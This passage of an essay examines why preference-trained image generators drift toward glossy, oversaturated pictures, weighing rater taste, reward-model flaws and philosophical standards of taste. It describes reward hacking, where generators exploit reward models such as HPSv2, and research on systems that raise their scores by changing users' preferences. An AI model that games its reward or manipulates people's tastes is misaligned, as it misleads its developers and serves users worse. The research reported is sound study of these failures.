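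One argument is that the trouble starts earlier, with the question developers ask raters. One critic of preference training compares it to buying a television. Shops run display sets at their brightest and most vivid settings because untrained shoppers who compare them side by side tend to pick the brightest. But someone who picks the brighter of two images may not want every image to be bright. Developers need to know which generator people would rather live with. They can't ask raters to compare every possible generator, so they ask about one pair of images at a time and add up the answers.

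A shopper may choose the bright set because it makes its neighbours look dull, then find it tiring to watch on its own at home. That would be a perceptual exploit in a fairly strict sense, since she chose the set because of a contrast that disappears in her living room. Developers could look for this effect by having raters score images one at a time. De Ridder's participants rated pictures instead of choosing between pairs, and they still favoured some extra colour, so contrast between neighbours is probably not the whole explanation.

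She may also like the bright picture at home but not want every picture she sees to look like it. In that case, nothing is wrong with her perception. She correctly reported which of two images she preferred, and the developer used her answer to decide how all images should look. Variety is a property of a set of images, so she can't express a wish for it by voting on a single pair. A reward model that scores each image separately also can't reward an image for being unlike the others. It would be better to show raters twenty images from each of two generators and ask which collection they would rather have.

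The argument therefore gives good reason to think that developers have asked the wrong question, but it doesn't show that glossy images exploit anyone's perception. The result could still be reward hacking. If the true reward is the quality of the whole collection, a generator that wins more votes by making every picture glossy fits Skalse and colleagues' definition even if no quirk of perception is involved.

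The argument is weaker for people who only want one picture. Someone making a birthday card never sees the collection of generated images, and the glossy version may be the best one for her. Uniformity is mostly a problem for people who see thousands of generated images, many of which they didn't ask for.

### Failures that raters don't want

Some results of training are hard to describe as anybody's taste. In *Pref-GRPO*, the researchers trained FLUX.1-dev to score higher on HPSv2, a reward model fitted to human choices. The score kept rising, but at about step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. When the researchers used another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards unnatural darkness instead, so a general taste for vivid colour can't explain both results.

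The problem didn't show up in other automatic scores. The generator trained on HPSv2 scored higher than the original on three measures not used in its training, including PickScore, which rose from 22.42 to 22.62. But on a separate test of how well images followed their prompts, the overall score fell from 61.3 to 58.8. The largest drop was in following a requested style, from 83.9 to 75.2.

The paper attributes part of the collapse to how training adjusts scores. Within the group of images for a prompt, training subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If a group has two images with scores of 3.00 and 3.02, the average is 3.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the adjusted scores are −1 and +1. Scores of 1 and 5 would also become −1 and +1. A trivial difference in score therefore affects the generator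 as much as a large one, which gives a mild preference another way to grow.

To test this, the researchers kept UnifiedReward but replaced each score with a win rate, the share of the other images in the group that the image beat. The images then darkened much less. Since the reward model was the same, the way the training method used its scores must have caused part of the darkening. But win rates also ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so the experiment doesn't clearly confirm the paper's explanation.

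*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar drift in another generator, Janus-Pro. Training on HPS scores made its images oversaturated, with vivid backgrounds. The researchers also found structural errors with every reward they tried, including one that only checked whether the requested objects were present. Rackets were misshapen, people had duplicated limbs, and in one image a human body merged with a bear's head.

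To test whether reward models detect such errors, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images. People had judged one image in each pair to be free of artefacts and the other to contain them. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs (53 percent), barely better than chance. A widely used aesthetic scorer did so in only 84 pairs (42 percent). People almost certainly don't want extra limbs, but raters who decide quickly may overlook them, so the reward models' failure to penalise them could come partly from human votes.

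The researchers then used about 200 labelled examples to build an extra reward for images without artefacts. When they added it to HPS training on the smaller version of Janus-Pro, the realism score, as judged by the language model GPT-4o, rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score, also from GPT-4o, fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Aesthetic scores fell in every run that included HPS, which the researchers attributed to less exaggerated colour. If GPT-4o's scores follow human taste even roughly, the correction removed something people liked along with the artefacts.

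### Raters, reward models or training data?

Raters' tastes can explain a modest push towards stronger colour and idealised faces, since people show both preferences in experiments without a reward model. They don't explain severe oversaturation well, because de Ridder's participants liked pictures less once the colour became too strong. Errors in the reward model, magnified by the training method, better explain the collapse at step 160.

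Chen and colleagues also attribute the gloss to the reward model. They write that HPS-v2.1 leads to overly smooth and glossy images and scores them higher than human evaluators would. In their example, the generator responded to a prompt for a minimalist image with an oily, over-rendered one, which a person scored low and the reward model scored high. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image, the reward model's score dropped.

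The illustration doesn't isolate gloss, since a person who wanted minimalism could mark the image down for ignoring the request without disliking shiny surfaces. Chen and colleagues also trained a generator with a correction for the suspected bias, and it had the best win rate in their user study. That supports their diagnosis, but the corrected generator also followed prompts better than the others in automatic tests, which may be why people chose it.

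Training data can produce some of the look before raters are involved, as StyleGAN2's unusually attractive faces suggest. Thomson (2025), in *AI systems and humans ‘see’ the world differently*, had a language model describe photographs and hand-drawn illustrations, then had an AI tool recreate the pictures from the descriptions. The new versions were much more saturated than the originals, although the descriptions largely ignored colour. Thomson attributes this to the high-contrast stock photographs in training data. But his comparison didn't vary the training data, and preference training could also have made the tool favour strong colour.

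These sources also overlap. If developers use an aesthetic scorer to select training pictures, people's ratings shape the data before preference training begins. The image company Krea partly blames this practice for the "AI look". Kirstain and colleagues suspected that colour also depends on the guidance setting, which users can change without further training.

Both *Pref-GRPO* and Chen and colleagues compared the same generator before and after preference training, which rules out the original data as the only cause of a change. To separate the raters' taste from the reward model's errors, researchers would also need people to vote, at several points during training, on glossy and plain images that fit the prompt equally well. If the reward model predicted that 70 percent of raters would choose the glossy image and only 55 percent did, the difference would be the model's error. None of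 these experiments measured blurred backgrounds separately, so we lack even a before-and-after comparison for that part of the glossy look.

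## Does a preference count if the viewer would drop it on reflection?

Under the reflective endorsement test, an image exploits a viewer if she approves of it now but would stop approving after thinking about the image, her reaction and what caused that reaction. Because her own judgment decides, nobody has to prove that glossy portraits are bad pictures, and a developer can't dismiss her preference merely by identifying the quirk of perception behind it.

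A viewer can withdraw her approval of an image and still like it. Suppose she picks the more vivid of two landscapes and then learns that most people do the same. The strong colours may stop pleasing her. Or they may still please her, just as the lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but she may decide that this pleasure is a poor reason to prefer the picture. Both responses should count as withdrawal, because a liking can persist even after the viewer discovers there is little reason for it.

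### Wanting to like what one likes

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of second thoughts of this kind in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish that she didn't want cigarettes. Frankfurt was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

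Frankfurt illustrates this with drug addicts who have equally strong cravings. An unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug, and when he acts on the craving instead, he can say that it moved him against his will. A willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt also describes a third addict, whom he calls a wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

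Raters can differ in the same way about their taste in pictures. One may be glad that she likes flawless skin, while another wishes she didn't. Many have probably never thought about it, since they judge a pair of images quickly and move on. For them, the test depends on a judgment they haven't made, so someone has to find out or guess what it would be.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, and his account needs two additions to apply to images. It describes how a person's desires fit together at one time, whatever their origin. A viewer could wholeheartedly endorse her liking for smooth faces without knowing that the pores are missing because of thousands of earlier votes. One of the additions is therefore a requirement that she know the cause.

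A test based on reflection also has to explain why a rater's second thoughts should outrank her first ones. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, with no obvious authority over the rest. For example, a rater might wish she didn't like glossy portraits because her friends sneer at them. That second-order desire may reflect her friends' taste more than her own.

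It matters what kind of reflection changes the viewer's mind. She might look at the picture for longer or more often, give reasons for liking it, or learn why it appeals to her. At least the first two can change a preference without improving it.

### Looking again

*Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, a 2013 paper by the philosophers Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, is the closest thing to a test of whether people still like a sugary style after seeing it repeatedly. It compared landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter, with pictures by Thomas Kinkade, a hugely popular American painter whose work critics have treated as a standard example of kitsch.

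More than 100 students took part, according to the University of Leeds' press release *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* The researchers showed one group some of the paintings once and others four or five times during classes. A control group saw none of them in class. Both groups then rated how much they liked each painting.

Students liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly. In the press release, one of the researchers says that students came to like Millais's paintings more. But *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) says only that the drop for Kinkade did not occur for Millais. If liking for Millais held steady, the experiment suggests that repeated viewing can put people off some pictures, but it doesn't show that it draws them towards better ones.

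Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of repeated exposure on how much people like a picture depends on its artistic value. They propose exposure as a rough test of whether a picture is any good, since people should come to like bad art less as they see more of it. Developers could apply this test to generated images by showing raters the same glossy portrait several times over a few weeks and checking whether they like it less.

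But a picture can also become more popular just because people see it repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Cutting (2003) looked for this effect in Impressionist paintings. He counted how often each painting appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries, then paired paintings by the same artist that were similar in date, content and style. Adults tended to prefer the painting that appeared in more books, although students in the main study said they recognised fewer than 3 percent of the images. Children aged six to nine showed no such preference and seemed to like paintings with brighter colours.

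Cutting then tried to reverse the adults' preference. Over 21 lectures, he showed students the less-published picture of each pair four times and the more-published one once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. At a later class, 116 students saw the 51 pairs side by side and chose the picture they liked better in each. They chose the more-published one 48 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent among students two years earlier who had not had the extra showings.

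The two groups were different people, so some of the nine-point gap could come from a difference in taste between years. But the shift appeared in 41 of the 50 pairs where there was any change, which makes a general effect of the showings more likely than a few odd results. The shift is hard to describe as reflection, because the students had seen each favoured picture for only about eight seconds in total, and nothing suggests that they discovered new merits in it.

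In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a later reply to critics, Cutting accepts that exposure might work differently for good and bad art. But he points out that one "bad" artist can't represent all bad art, and that researchers would need at least two good and two bad painters from the same period. Kinkade and Millais differ in much besides quality, including the century they worked in. Cutting also points out that overexposure is a familiar effect in its own right, since a person can tire of a good song.

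When planning a follow-up study, Meskin and colleagues considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings as examples of bad art, but dropped him because they came to like the pictures. This was reasonable by their own test, which expects people to like bad pictures less with repeated viewing. But if researchers remove every supposedly bad picture that people come to like more, the remaining pictures will tend to confirm the theory.

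These experiments also tell us little about careful looking. Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, observes that people in them usually judged a picture in under a second. He contrasts this with the philosopher Richard Wollheim, who spent about two hours on average in front of a painting before trusting his judgment of it. Nanay doesn't think first impressions are irrelevant to considered judgments, but a snap reaction that changes after a few more glimpses is still not a considered judgment. A developer may find that people like a portrait less after five showings. The portrait may have a real defect, or it may just have become boring, in which case a rater who sees it only once would have no reason to take back her vote.

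### Giving reasons

Asking people to explain a preference seems more like reflection than showing them the picture again. But *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) found that explaining their preferences led people to make choices they were later less satisfied with.

The researchers showed 43 female students five posters. Two reproduced paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters and then unexpectedly got to choose one to take home. The posters were rolled up with only the blank side showing, and the experimenter left the room, so nobody watched them choose.

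Of the 21 women who had written about their studies, 20 took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. An average of 25 days later, another experimenter phoned and reached 40 of the women. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it now, and how much they would sell it for. The researchers converted the answers to a common scale with an average of about zero. The women who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26.

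The women who gave reasons liked the posters they chose. At the time, they rated them slightly higher than the other women rated theirs. Wilson and colleagues think some qualities are easier to put into words than others. The women found about twice as many reasons to like the humorous posters as to dislike them (1.95 against 0.92 on average), and then adopted the attitude their reasons implied. Once the posters were on the wall and nobody was asking for reasons, their usual taste returned.

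This explanation is less secure than the main result. It predicts that the women least satisfied with their posters would be those who gave reasons and took a humorous one. That was the case, but the researchers reached only six of these women, and the difference was not statistically reliable. The experiment was also small and involved only women. Satisfaction fell mainly among those who had taken few art courses, which makes sense if people with more training can find words for what they like.

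Giving reasons for their preferences cut the share of women who took one of the two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, from 95 to 64 percent. If giving reasons counts as reflection, the test implies that these paintings count as exploits for roughly three in ten of the women. This seems absurd, especially as the women who had not given reasons were happier with their posters weeks later.

A developer who asks raters to justify their choices could run into the same trouble. Asking for reasons will favour the picture whose good points are easiest to describe. This could help or hurt glossy pictures, since "the colours are lovely" and "it looks fake" are both easy to write.

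Wilson and colleagues don't reject introspection in general. They cite evidence that people who attend to their feelings without explaining them don't change their attitudes in this way. They also accept that it's better to examine some reactions, such as racial prejudice. Thinking for longer might help too, but in another experiment they mention, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

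The poster experiment is useful here mainly because of how it measured a good choice. In an earlier study, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), students who analysed their reasons for liking various strawberry jams agreed less with expert ratings. But as Wilson and colleagues admit, there is no harm in disagreeing with experts about jam if you enjoy the one you chose. In the poster experiment, the researchers instead relied on the women's own judgements, phoning them after they had lived with their pictures for several weeks. A viewer's judgement at that point is a more plausible guide to what she would endorse than anything she writes down in the few minutes before choosing.

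### Learning why the image appeals

The reasons the women gave for liking a poster were guesses about what caused them to like it, and were probably often wrong. In the test, the viewer would instead learn the true cause of her reaction and then decide what to make of it.

Neither the exposure studies nor the poster experiment told people what had shaped their preferences and then asked them to choose again. Cutting could have told his students that they liked a particular Renoir partly because they had seen it before, but he didn't set out to study whether they would change their minds. People often like an image despite what they know or suspect about it. De Ridder's participants preferred colours they rated as somewhat unnatural, and Kenig's three surgeons gave high marks to faces they suspected were generated. But neither group had learned anything about the causes of their own preferences.

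Learning what caused a preference should matter most when it undercuts the reason the viewer thought she had for it. A viewer might choose a portrait because its warm light seems to capture her grandmother's kindness. If she then learns that the generator gives every face the same light, she loses that reason, though she may still find the picture pretty. If she had chosen it only because it was pretty, learning this would not affect her reason.

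Some causes of a preference might also work through a false belief. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, tested whether repeated viewing makes people more likely to think a human made a piece of AI-generated art. It did in her first study, but not in a larger one. If the effect had held up, the case for telling viewers about it would have been clear, since some might value a picture more because they wrongly believed a person had painted it.

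A direct experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could have raters choose between a glossy and a plain image, explain to some of them why people tend to favour gloss, and ask all the raters to choose again immediately and a few weeks later. The main danger is that some raters might switch out of politeness, because being told that their favourite portrait appeals to a quirk of their visual system sounds like a criticism.

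To check for this, the researchers could give another group an equally unflattering explanation for liking the plain image, such as that people choose grainy pictures because they associate grain with serious photography. If raters turned against whichever image the explanation was about, this would show only that they were easily swayed. If they gave up the glossy image more readily than the plain one, and still preferred the plain one weeks later, that would be good evidence that they didn't endorse their preference for gloss.

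### When the generator has shaped the taste

A viewer who knows exactly why she likes glossy images might still endorse that preference because she has spent years looking at them. A generator can help form the taste by which people later judge it, so her endorsement, though sincere and well informed, would be weak evidence that the generator had served her well.

Cutting's result suggests that this can happen with very little exposure. But his students judged the same pictures they had already seen, whereas people who look at generated images mostly see new ones in a familiar style. Nanay makes this distinction and argues that research on exposure to art has tested only repeated pictures. To learn whether people acquire a taste for a style, he says, researchers would have to show them some Impressionist paintings and then measure how much they like other Impressionist paintings.

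Two experiments outside art hint that such a taste could spread. Nanay cites one in which people who had seen several faces came to like a composite of them that they had never seen. If generated faces are close to average, as Miller and colleagues found, seeing many of them might make the next one more appealing. Cutting mentions another experiment, with Chinese characters and polygons, in which exposure had a large effect on how much people liked the ones they had seen and a smaller effect on how much they liked new ones of the same kind.

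Other results point the opposite way. Smith found that repetition did not make people like abstract paintings more, and that three showings made the paintings less moving. *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a set of experiments that found substantial evidence that seeing a face repeatedly had no overall effect on how much people thought they would like the person. Repetition made people like Kinkade's paintings less. So it is unclear whether seeing many glossy images makes people like gloss more or grow tired of it.

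If tastes do shift, it is unclear which taste the generator should satisfy. Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues (2024) set out this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual mathematical model of a system in training has a fixed reward function, but in their model it can change over time, partly because of what the system does.

Suppose a viewer scores plain pictures 5 and glossy ones 4. After three glossy pictures she gets used to the style and scores it 8, while her score for plain pictures stays at 5. Over ten pictures, an all-plain generator earns 50 points, and an all-glossy one earns 68, with 4 for each of the first three pictures and 8 for each of the rest. A system trained to maximise the scores she gives at the time would therefore do better by changing her taste. By her original taste, the ten glossy pictures are worth only 40, so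 she would have been better off with the plain ones, but by her later taste they are worth 80.

A viewer whose taste changes might endorse either the old taste or the new one on reflection, depending on when someone asks her. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when preferences can change. They find that each one either allows influence that seems undesirable or makes the system too cautious to be much use, and they conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

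The example doesn't describe how developers currently train most image generators. A fixed reward model scores the images, rather than viewers whose taste the generator could change, so training doesn't directly reward the generator for making people like gloss more. Any influence on taste would come over repeated rounds of training, as people see the generator's pictures, some of them later become raters, and their votes go into the next reward model. A service that adjusted its images to each user over months, and trained on that user's continuing approval, would be much closer to Carroll and colleagues' case.

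The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes another way a person's standards can change, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to reason with that version instead. For example, a person buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about her step count.

An illustrator who posts generated pictures online might go through the same change. At first she wants them to be strange, funny or true to a place she remembers. After a year of watching which ones get the most likes, she may judge her own work by whether it looks likely to be popular. If she then reflected on her preference for a glossy version of a picture, she would judge it by that standard and keep the preference.

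Value capture describes the illustrator's case better than the ordinary rater's. A rater who compares two images usually sees no score, so she has no number to adopt as her goal. Developers do see scores, so a team that set out to make pictures people would love, and now checks each new version with an aesthetic scorer, may be more at risk of capture than the people whose votes trained the scorer.

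### Which influences would discredit a taste?

The obvious reply is that outside influences shape everyone's taste. The adults in Cutting's study liked the Impressionist pictures they had probably seen most often on posters, calendars and book covers. He sees nothing sinister in this, calling it "part of the same force that binds a culture". If outside influence were enough to disqualify a preference, it would disqualify a love of Monet as well as a liking for glossy portraits.

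A preference can also count when someone instilled it deliberately. Nanay describes how the art historian Heinrich Wölfflin, largely for political reasons, wanted to teach young Germans to appreciate the painterly style of artists such as Rembrandt by showing them many examples of it. A student who came to love Rembrandt this way would have acquired the taste because someone meant her to, but we would hardly tell her that her enjoyment doesn't count.

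There is fair reason to be suspicious of a taste when whoever shapes it also profits from it. This applies to a company whose generator helps to form its customers' preferences, but it also applies to museums. Cutting points out that when the public comes to like the pictures that museums and publishers show it, its appreciation rewards them and encourages them to show the same pictures again. A generator creates roughly the same loop, though it could run much faster.

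Another test is whether the viewer would object to the influence if she knew about it. This would catch a service that secretly showed people glossy pictures to make them want more. But the test fails if the influence has also changed her view of such methods. Asking instead whether she would have objected beforehand ignores what she has learned since. For example, someone who had never heard jazz might wrongly have refused to spend a year listening to it.

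A viewer's endorsement means less when she has seen only one kind of picture, so it may be better to look at how the influence affects her alternatives. Wölfflin's student could still look at a Holbein, which is in the contrasting linear style, and decide that she preferred it. A viewer whose pictures nearly all come from one generator may have little to compare them with. The version of FLUX.1-dev that Chen and colleagues tested kept its usual look even when prompts asked for black and white, so its users couldn't easily have found out whether they liked something else.

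Developers can partly undo this kind of influence, so they can test for it. They could show people who say they prefer gloss a few weeks of varied pictures, tell them what is known about why gloss appeals, and then ask again. The mix would have to include glossy pictures, because people might come to like the new ones just from seeing them often. If most people changed their minds, their preference had depended on seeing little else, and developers would have good reason to stop training on it. If they still preferred gloss, the generator's role in shaping their taste would be a much weaker reason not to count their votes.

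## Should better-informed viewers set the standard?

Under reflective endorsement, a viewer is the final judge of her own preference, however little she knows about pictures. The test under the informed-rater standard is whether people who know more would share that preference. But "knowing more" can mean knowing the relevant facts or being trained to evaluate images, and these can lead to opposite judgments of the same image.

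Giving a rater more facts corrects her mistakes, while deferring to an expert replaces her taste with someone else's. Suppose she picks a glossy portrait of a guitarist over a plainer one. Someone could tell her that the guitar strings are slack, that a generator made the picture, and that a music school wants it for a leaflet on how to hold the instrument, then let her choose again by her own taste. Or the developer could set her vote aside and ask an experienced illustrator, who might reject the portrait for its sugary light even if the rater had noticed the light too.

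### Hume, Mill and Railton

The classic case for trained taste is David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume took the standard to be the joint verdict of "true judges", critics with good sense and fine discrimination who have had practice, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. He thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. The essay's best-known line, that beauty exists only in the mind and each mind perceives a different beauty, belongs to a view that Hume set out and then qualified. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), a study of how much designers disagree, opens by quoting that line.

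Hume illustrates fine discrimination with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a wine and both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. An illustrator who spots slack guitar strings is like these tasters, because anyone can check the strings once she points them out. If she says that the light is sugary, she has no comparable evidence to show. Hume also accepted that good critics can differ without either being at fault, since a man may love Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty.

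John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), held that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who know both decidedly prefer. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill was comparing kinds of pleasure, such as intellectual and bodily ones, rather than individual pictures. His test doesn't obviously require professional judges when applied to images. A person who had lived with glossy and plain pictures on her wall, and could enjoy both, would be a competent judge.

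Peter Railton's approach in *Moral Realism* (1986) is to imagine the same person with better information. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids instead. The informed self advises the actual person and takes into account what that person is like. A rater's informed self might have lost interest in glossy portraits but still recommend that she choose one for her grandmother's birthday card.

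### Flaws that take time to see

A rater who judges quickly can miss things she would care about. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, measured how much a longer look helps. On a public website run from Northwestern University, 37,568 people judged whether images were photographs or AI-generated. The main set had 149 photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. After a participant's first five images, the site randomly limited each viewing to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit.

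People recognised 72 percent of the generated images in one second, 77 percent in five, 80 percent in ten and 82 percent in twenty. With photographs, they also improved from 72 to 77 percent in the first five seconds, but then levelled off. A longer look helped far more with some images. For one, accuracy rose from 27 percent at one second to 70 percent at twenty.

The extra time helped most with objects that couldn't work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Accuracy on images with such flaws rose by 18 points when viewing time went from one second to unlimited. It rose by 11 points both for images with anatomical errors and for those with "stylistic artefacts", a category that includes waxy skin, shine and cinematic light. Kamali and colleagues think people can often spot anatomical and stylistic problems at a glance. If so, it is worth giving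 raters more time to catch broken objects, but those who like shiny skin have usually noticed the shine already.

Blurred backgrounds may be different. People found generated portraits harder to recognise as generated than full-length figures (72.7 percent against 77.2), and the researchers suggest that this is partly because blur hides detail. A generator could therefore win votes with blur because it leaves less room for visible mistakes, even if nobody likes blur for its own sake. This seems similar to the robot hand, which concealed a real failure, except that a generated picture has nothing behind the blur to conceal. The viewer gets a picture with less detail and fewer mistakes.

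The experiment measured whether people could recognise generated images, not whether they liked them. Participants were looking for fakes, which raters don't usually do, and the researchers had picked images that didn't look generated at first glance. A viewer may also notice that an image is artificial and prefer it anyway. *Judging AI-generated paintings* describes another experiment in which people told unlabelled generated paintings from human ones better than chance, and still liked the generated ones more.

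### Does a label inform or prejudice?

Telling people that a machine made a picture tends to lower their opinion of it. In *Neural correlates of evaluative bias*, 125 people across two experiments rated paintings labeled as made by a human or by AI. The paintings were identical, but people gave them lower ratings under the AI label. Other research conflicts with this finding, and Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues suggest in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* that this is partly because only some experiments ask people to compare works.

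De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled the results of experiments published between 2017 and 2024. AI labels had a small negative effect on sensory and emotional responses and a moderate one on judgments of meaning. Results varied considerably between studies, and effect sizes depended on the viewers' age and the style of the art, among other things. The sensory result comes from only six studies.

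A lower rating could be a reasonable response to the label or a prejudiced one. Someone who values a painting as the record of a person's effort has good reason to think less of it on learning that nobody made the effort. But a label doesn't change a picture's colours, so if people see them as weaker because of it, as the title of PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive color and brightness* suggests, the label has distorted their judgment. In De Rooij's results, the largest effect was on meaning, where it is most reasonable to care who made the work. Information about human art seems to work similarly. According to the review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, background facts about a work increase non-experts' understanding and interest more than their pleasure.

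Many viewers have false beliefs that a label could correct. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Readers judged whether a person or a machine had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-generated, and then named a favourite. Among the 9,152 readers who named and judged a favourite, 76.6 percent thought a human had made it, compared with 54.6 percent of the other readers who judged the same pictures. Even among the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-generated favourite, and 80 percent of those readers believed it was human work. The organiser had screened out pictures with obvious defects, and the blog's readers may not be typical, so the figures could be lower elsewhere. Still, many of the readers who disliked AI art would presumably have wanted to know if their favourite was AI-generated.

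It is less clear how labels could help train a generator. When a rater compares two generated images, both carry the same label, which may lower her opinion of each but gives her no reason to prefer the plain one.

A label could even make her vote harder to interpret. In the blog test, readers who explained a judgment by calling a picture "too perfect", "too smooth" or something similar judged it human only 28 percent of the time. If a reminder about AI leads raters to reject whatever looks most machine-made, glossy images will lose votes because raters dislike AI, and a developer who concluded that they dislike gloss would be wrong.

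Knowing the image's purpose is more useful, because the purpose can favour one picture over the other. Someone choosing an illustration for a guitar lesson has a reason to care about slack strings, but someone choosing a party invitation may not. None of these labelling studies shows how much raters' choices would change if developers told them the purpose, which seems worth testing.

### How much do trained designers agree?

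Hume's standard is a joint verdict, so it only works if good judges mostly agree. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested for such agreement among ten professional graphic designers, each with 4 to 10 years' experience. The designers judged posters, logos, invitations and similar designs from four recent generators (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) without knowing which generator had made each one.

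One group of five designers worked from briefs that described the purpose and style of a design. They ranked the results by overall preference, mood and tone, visual hierarchy (how well the layout guides the eye), colour harmony and typographic craft. The other five worked from briefs that gave the purpose and a literal description of the layout. They ranked the results by overall preference and by the accuracy of the colours, the spatial arrangement and the text. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. For each prompt, a designer compared the four generators' designs two at a time, and the six choices produced a ranking.

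The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau. For two designers, it is the number of pairs they put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two designers agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, their tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones average 0.

Zhu and colleagues computed the same statistic for groups of five people ranking four kinds of sushi, four films, or four generated images in the photographic style that most preference datasets use. The last column below shows the share of pairs on which two people would agree, calculated from each average tau as (1 + tau)/2.

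| What people ranked | Average tau | Agreement on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Photo-style generated images | 0.302 | 65% |
| Designs: accuracy of text | 0.224 | 61% |
| Films | 0.216 | 61% |
| Designs: spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 59% |
| Designs: overall preference, description group | 0.163 | 58% |
| Designs: overall preference, style group | 0.159 | 58% |
| Designs: mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% |
| Designs: colour accuracy | 0.144 | 57% |
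| Sushi | 0.144 | 57% |
| Designs: visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% |
| Designs: typographic craft | 0.119 | 56% |
| Designs: colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% |
| Random rankings | 0 | 50% |

The designers agreed slightly more than chance would explain on every criterion. They agreed most about whether the text was right, which the brief largely settles, and least about colour harmony, where agreement was barely above chance. The experiment compared four strong generators whose designs may have been close in quality, so designers might still agree that a badly oversaturated picture is ugly. But colour is a large part of the dispute about generated images, and the results give little support to the idea that trained taste could settle finer questions about it.

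The figure for photo-style images comes from crowdworkers who ranked different pictures by different generators, so it doesn't show that professionals agree less than other people do.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the designers fell into rival camps by looking for cycles, in which a majority prefers design A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle on about 21 percent of prompts, but the designers' rankings did so on only 6 to 15 percent, depending on the criterion. The researchers conclude that the designers shared a weak common taste and that the rest was individual noise, but the low rate of cycles doesn't rule out two opposed camps. If three designers liked one style and two liked its opposite, the three would win every vote and no cycle would appear.

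Existing automatic judges did poorly at predicting the designers. Six vision-language models and three scorers, including HPSv2.1 and PickScore, matched the majority of five designers on between 49.9 and 54.3 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. Zhu and colleagues compare this with 74.1 percent for a single designer, but that figure counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. The votes split 5–0 on 17.3 percent of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1 percent and 3–2 on 46.6 percent. If we compare each designer with the other four and give half credit for ties, the average match is

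0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60.

So the automatic judges scored at least about 6 points below a fellow designer, rather than 20. A small model that the researchers trained on the designers' own choices reached 61 percent.

### Different tastes or careless choices?

Peng and colleagues found somewhat more agreement in a similar experiment. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, compared the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced by writing code. Two designers chose the same screen 62.4 percent of the time. The paper summarises this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by luck:

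alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The designers chose the two options about equally often, so by chance they would disagree on about half the pairs. They disagreed on 37.6 percent, so alpha is 1 − 0.376/0.5, or about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. When chance disagreement is one half, alpha equals Kendall's tau for a set of pairs, so we can roughly compare 0.25 with the 0.10 to 0.22 in *TASTE*.

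*DesignPref* suggests that designers agree so little because they have different but steady tastes, not because they choose carelessly. Models trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's preferences better than a model trained on everyone's choices, even though the shared model had 20 times as much data. If the disagreement were just noise, training on a designer's own past choices would not have given better predictions.

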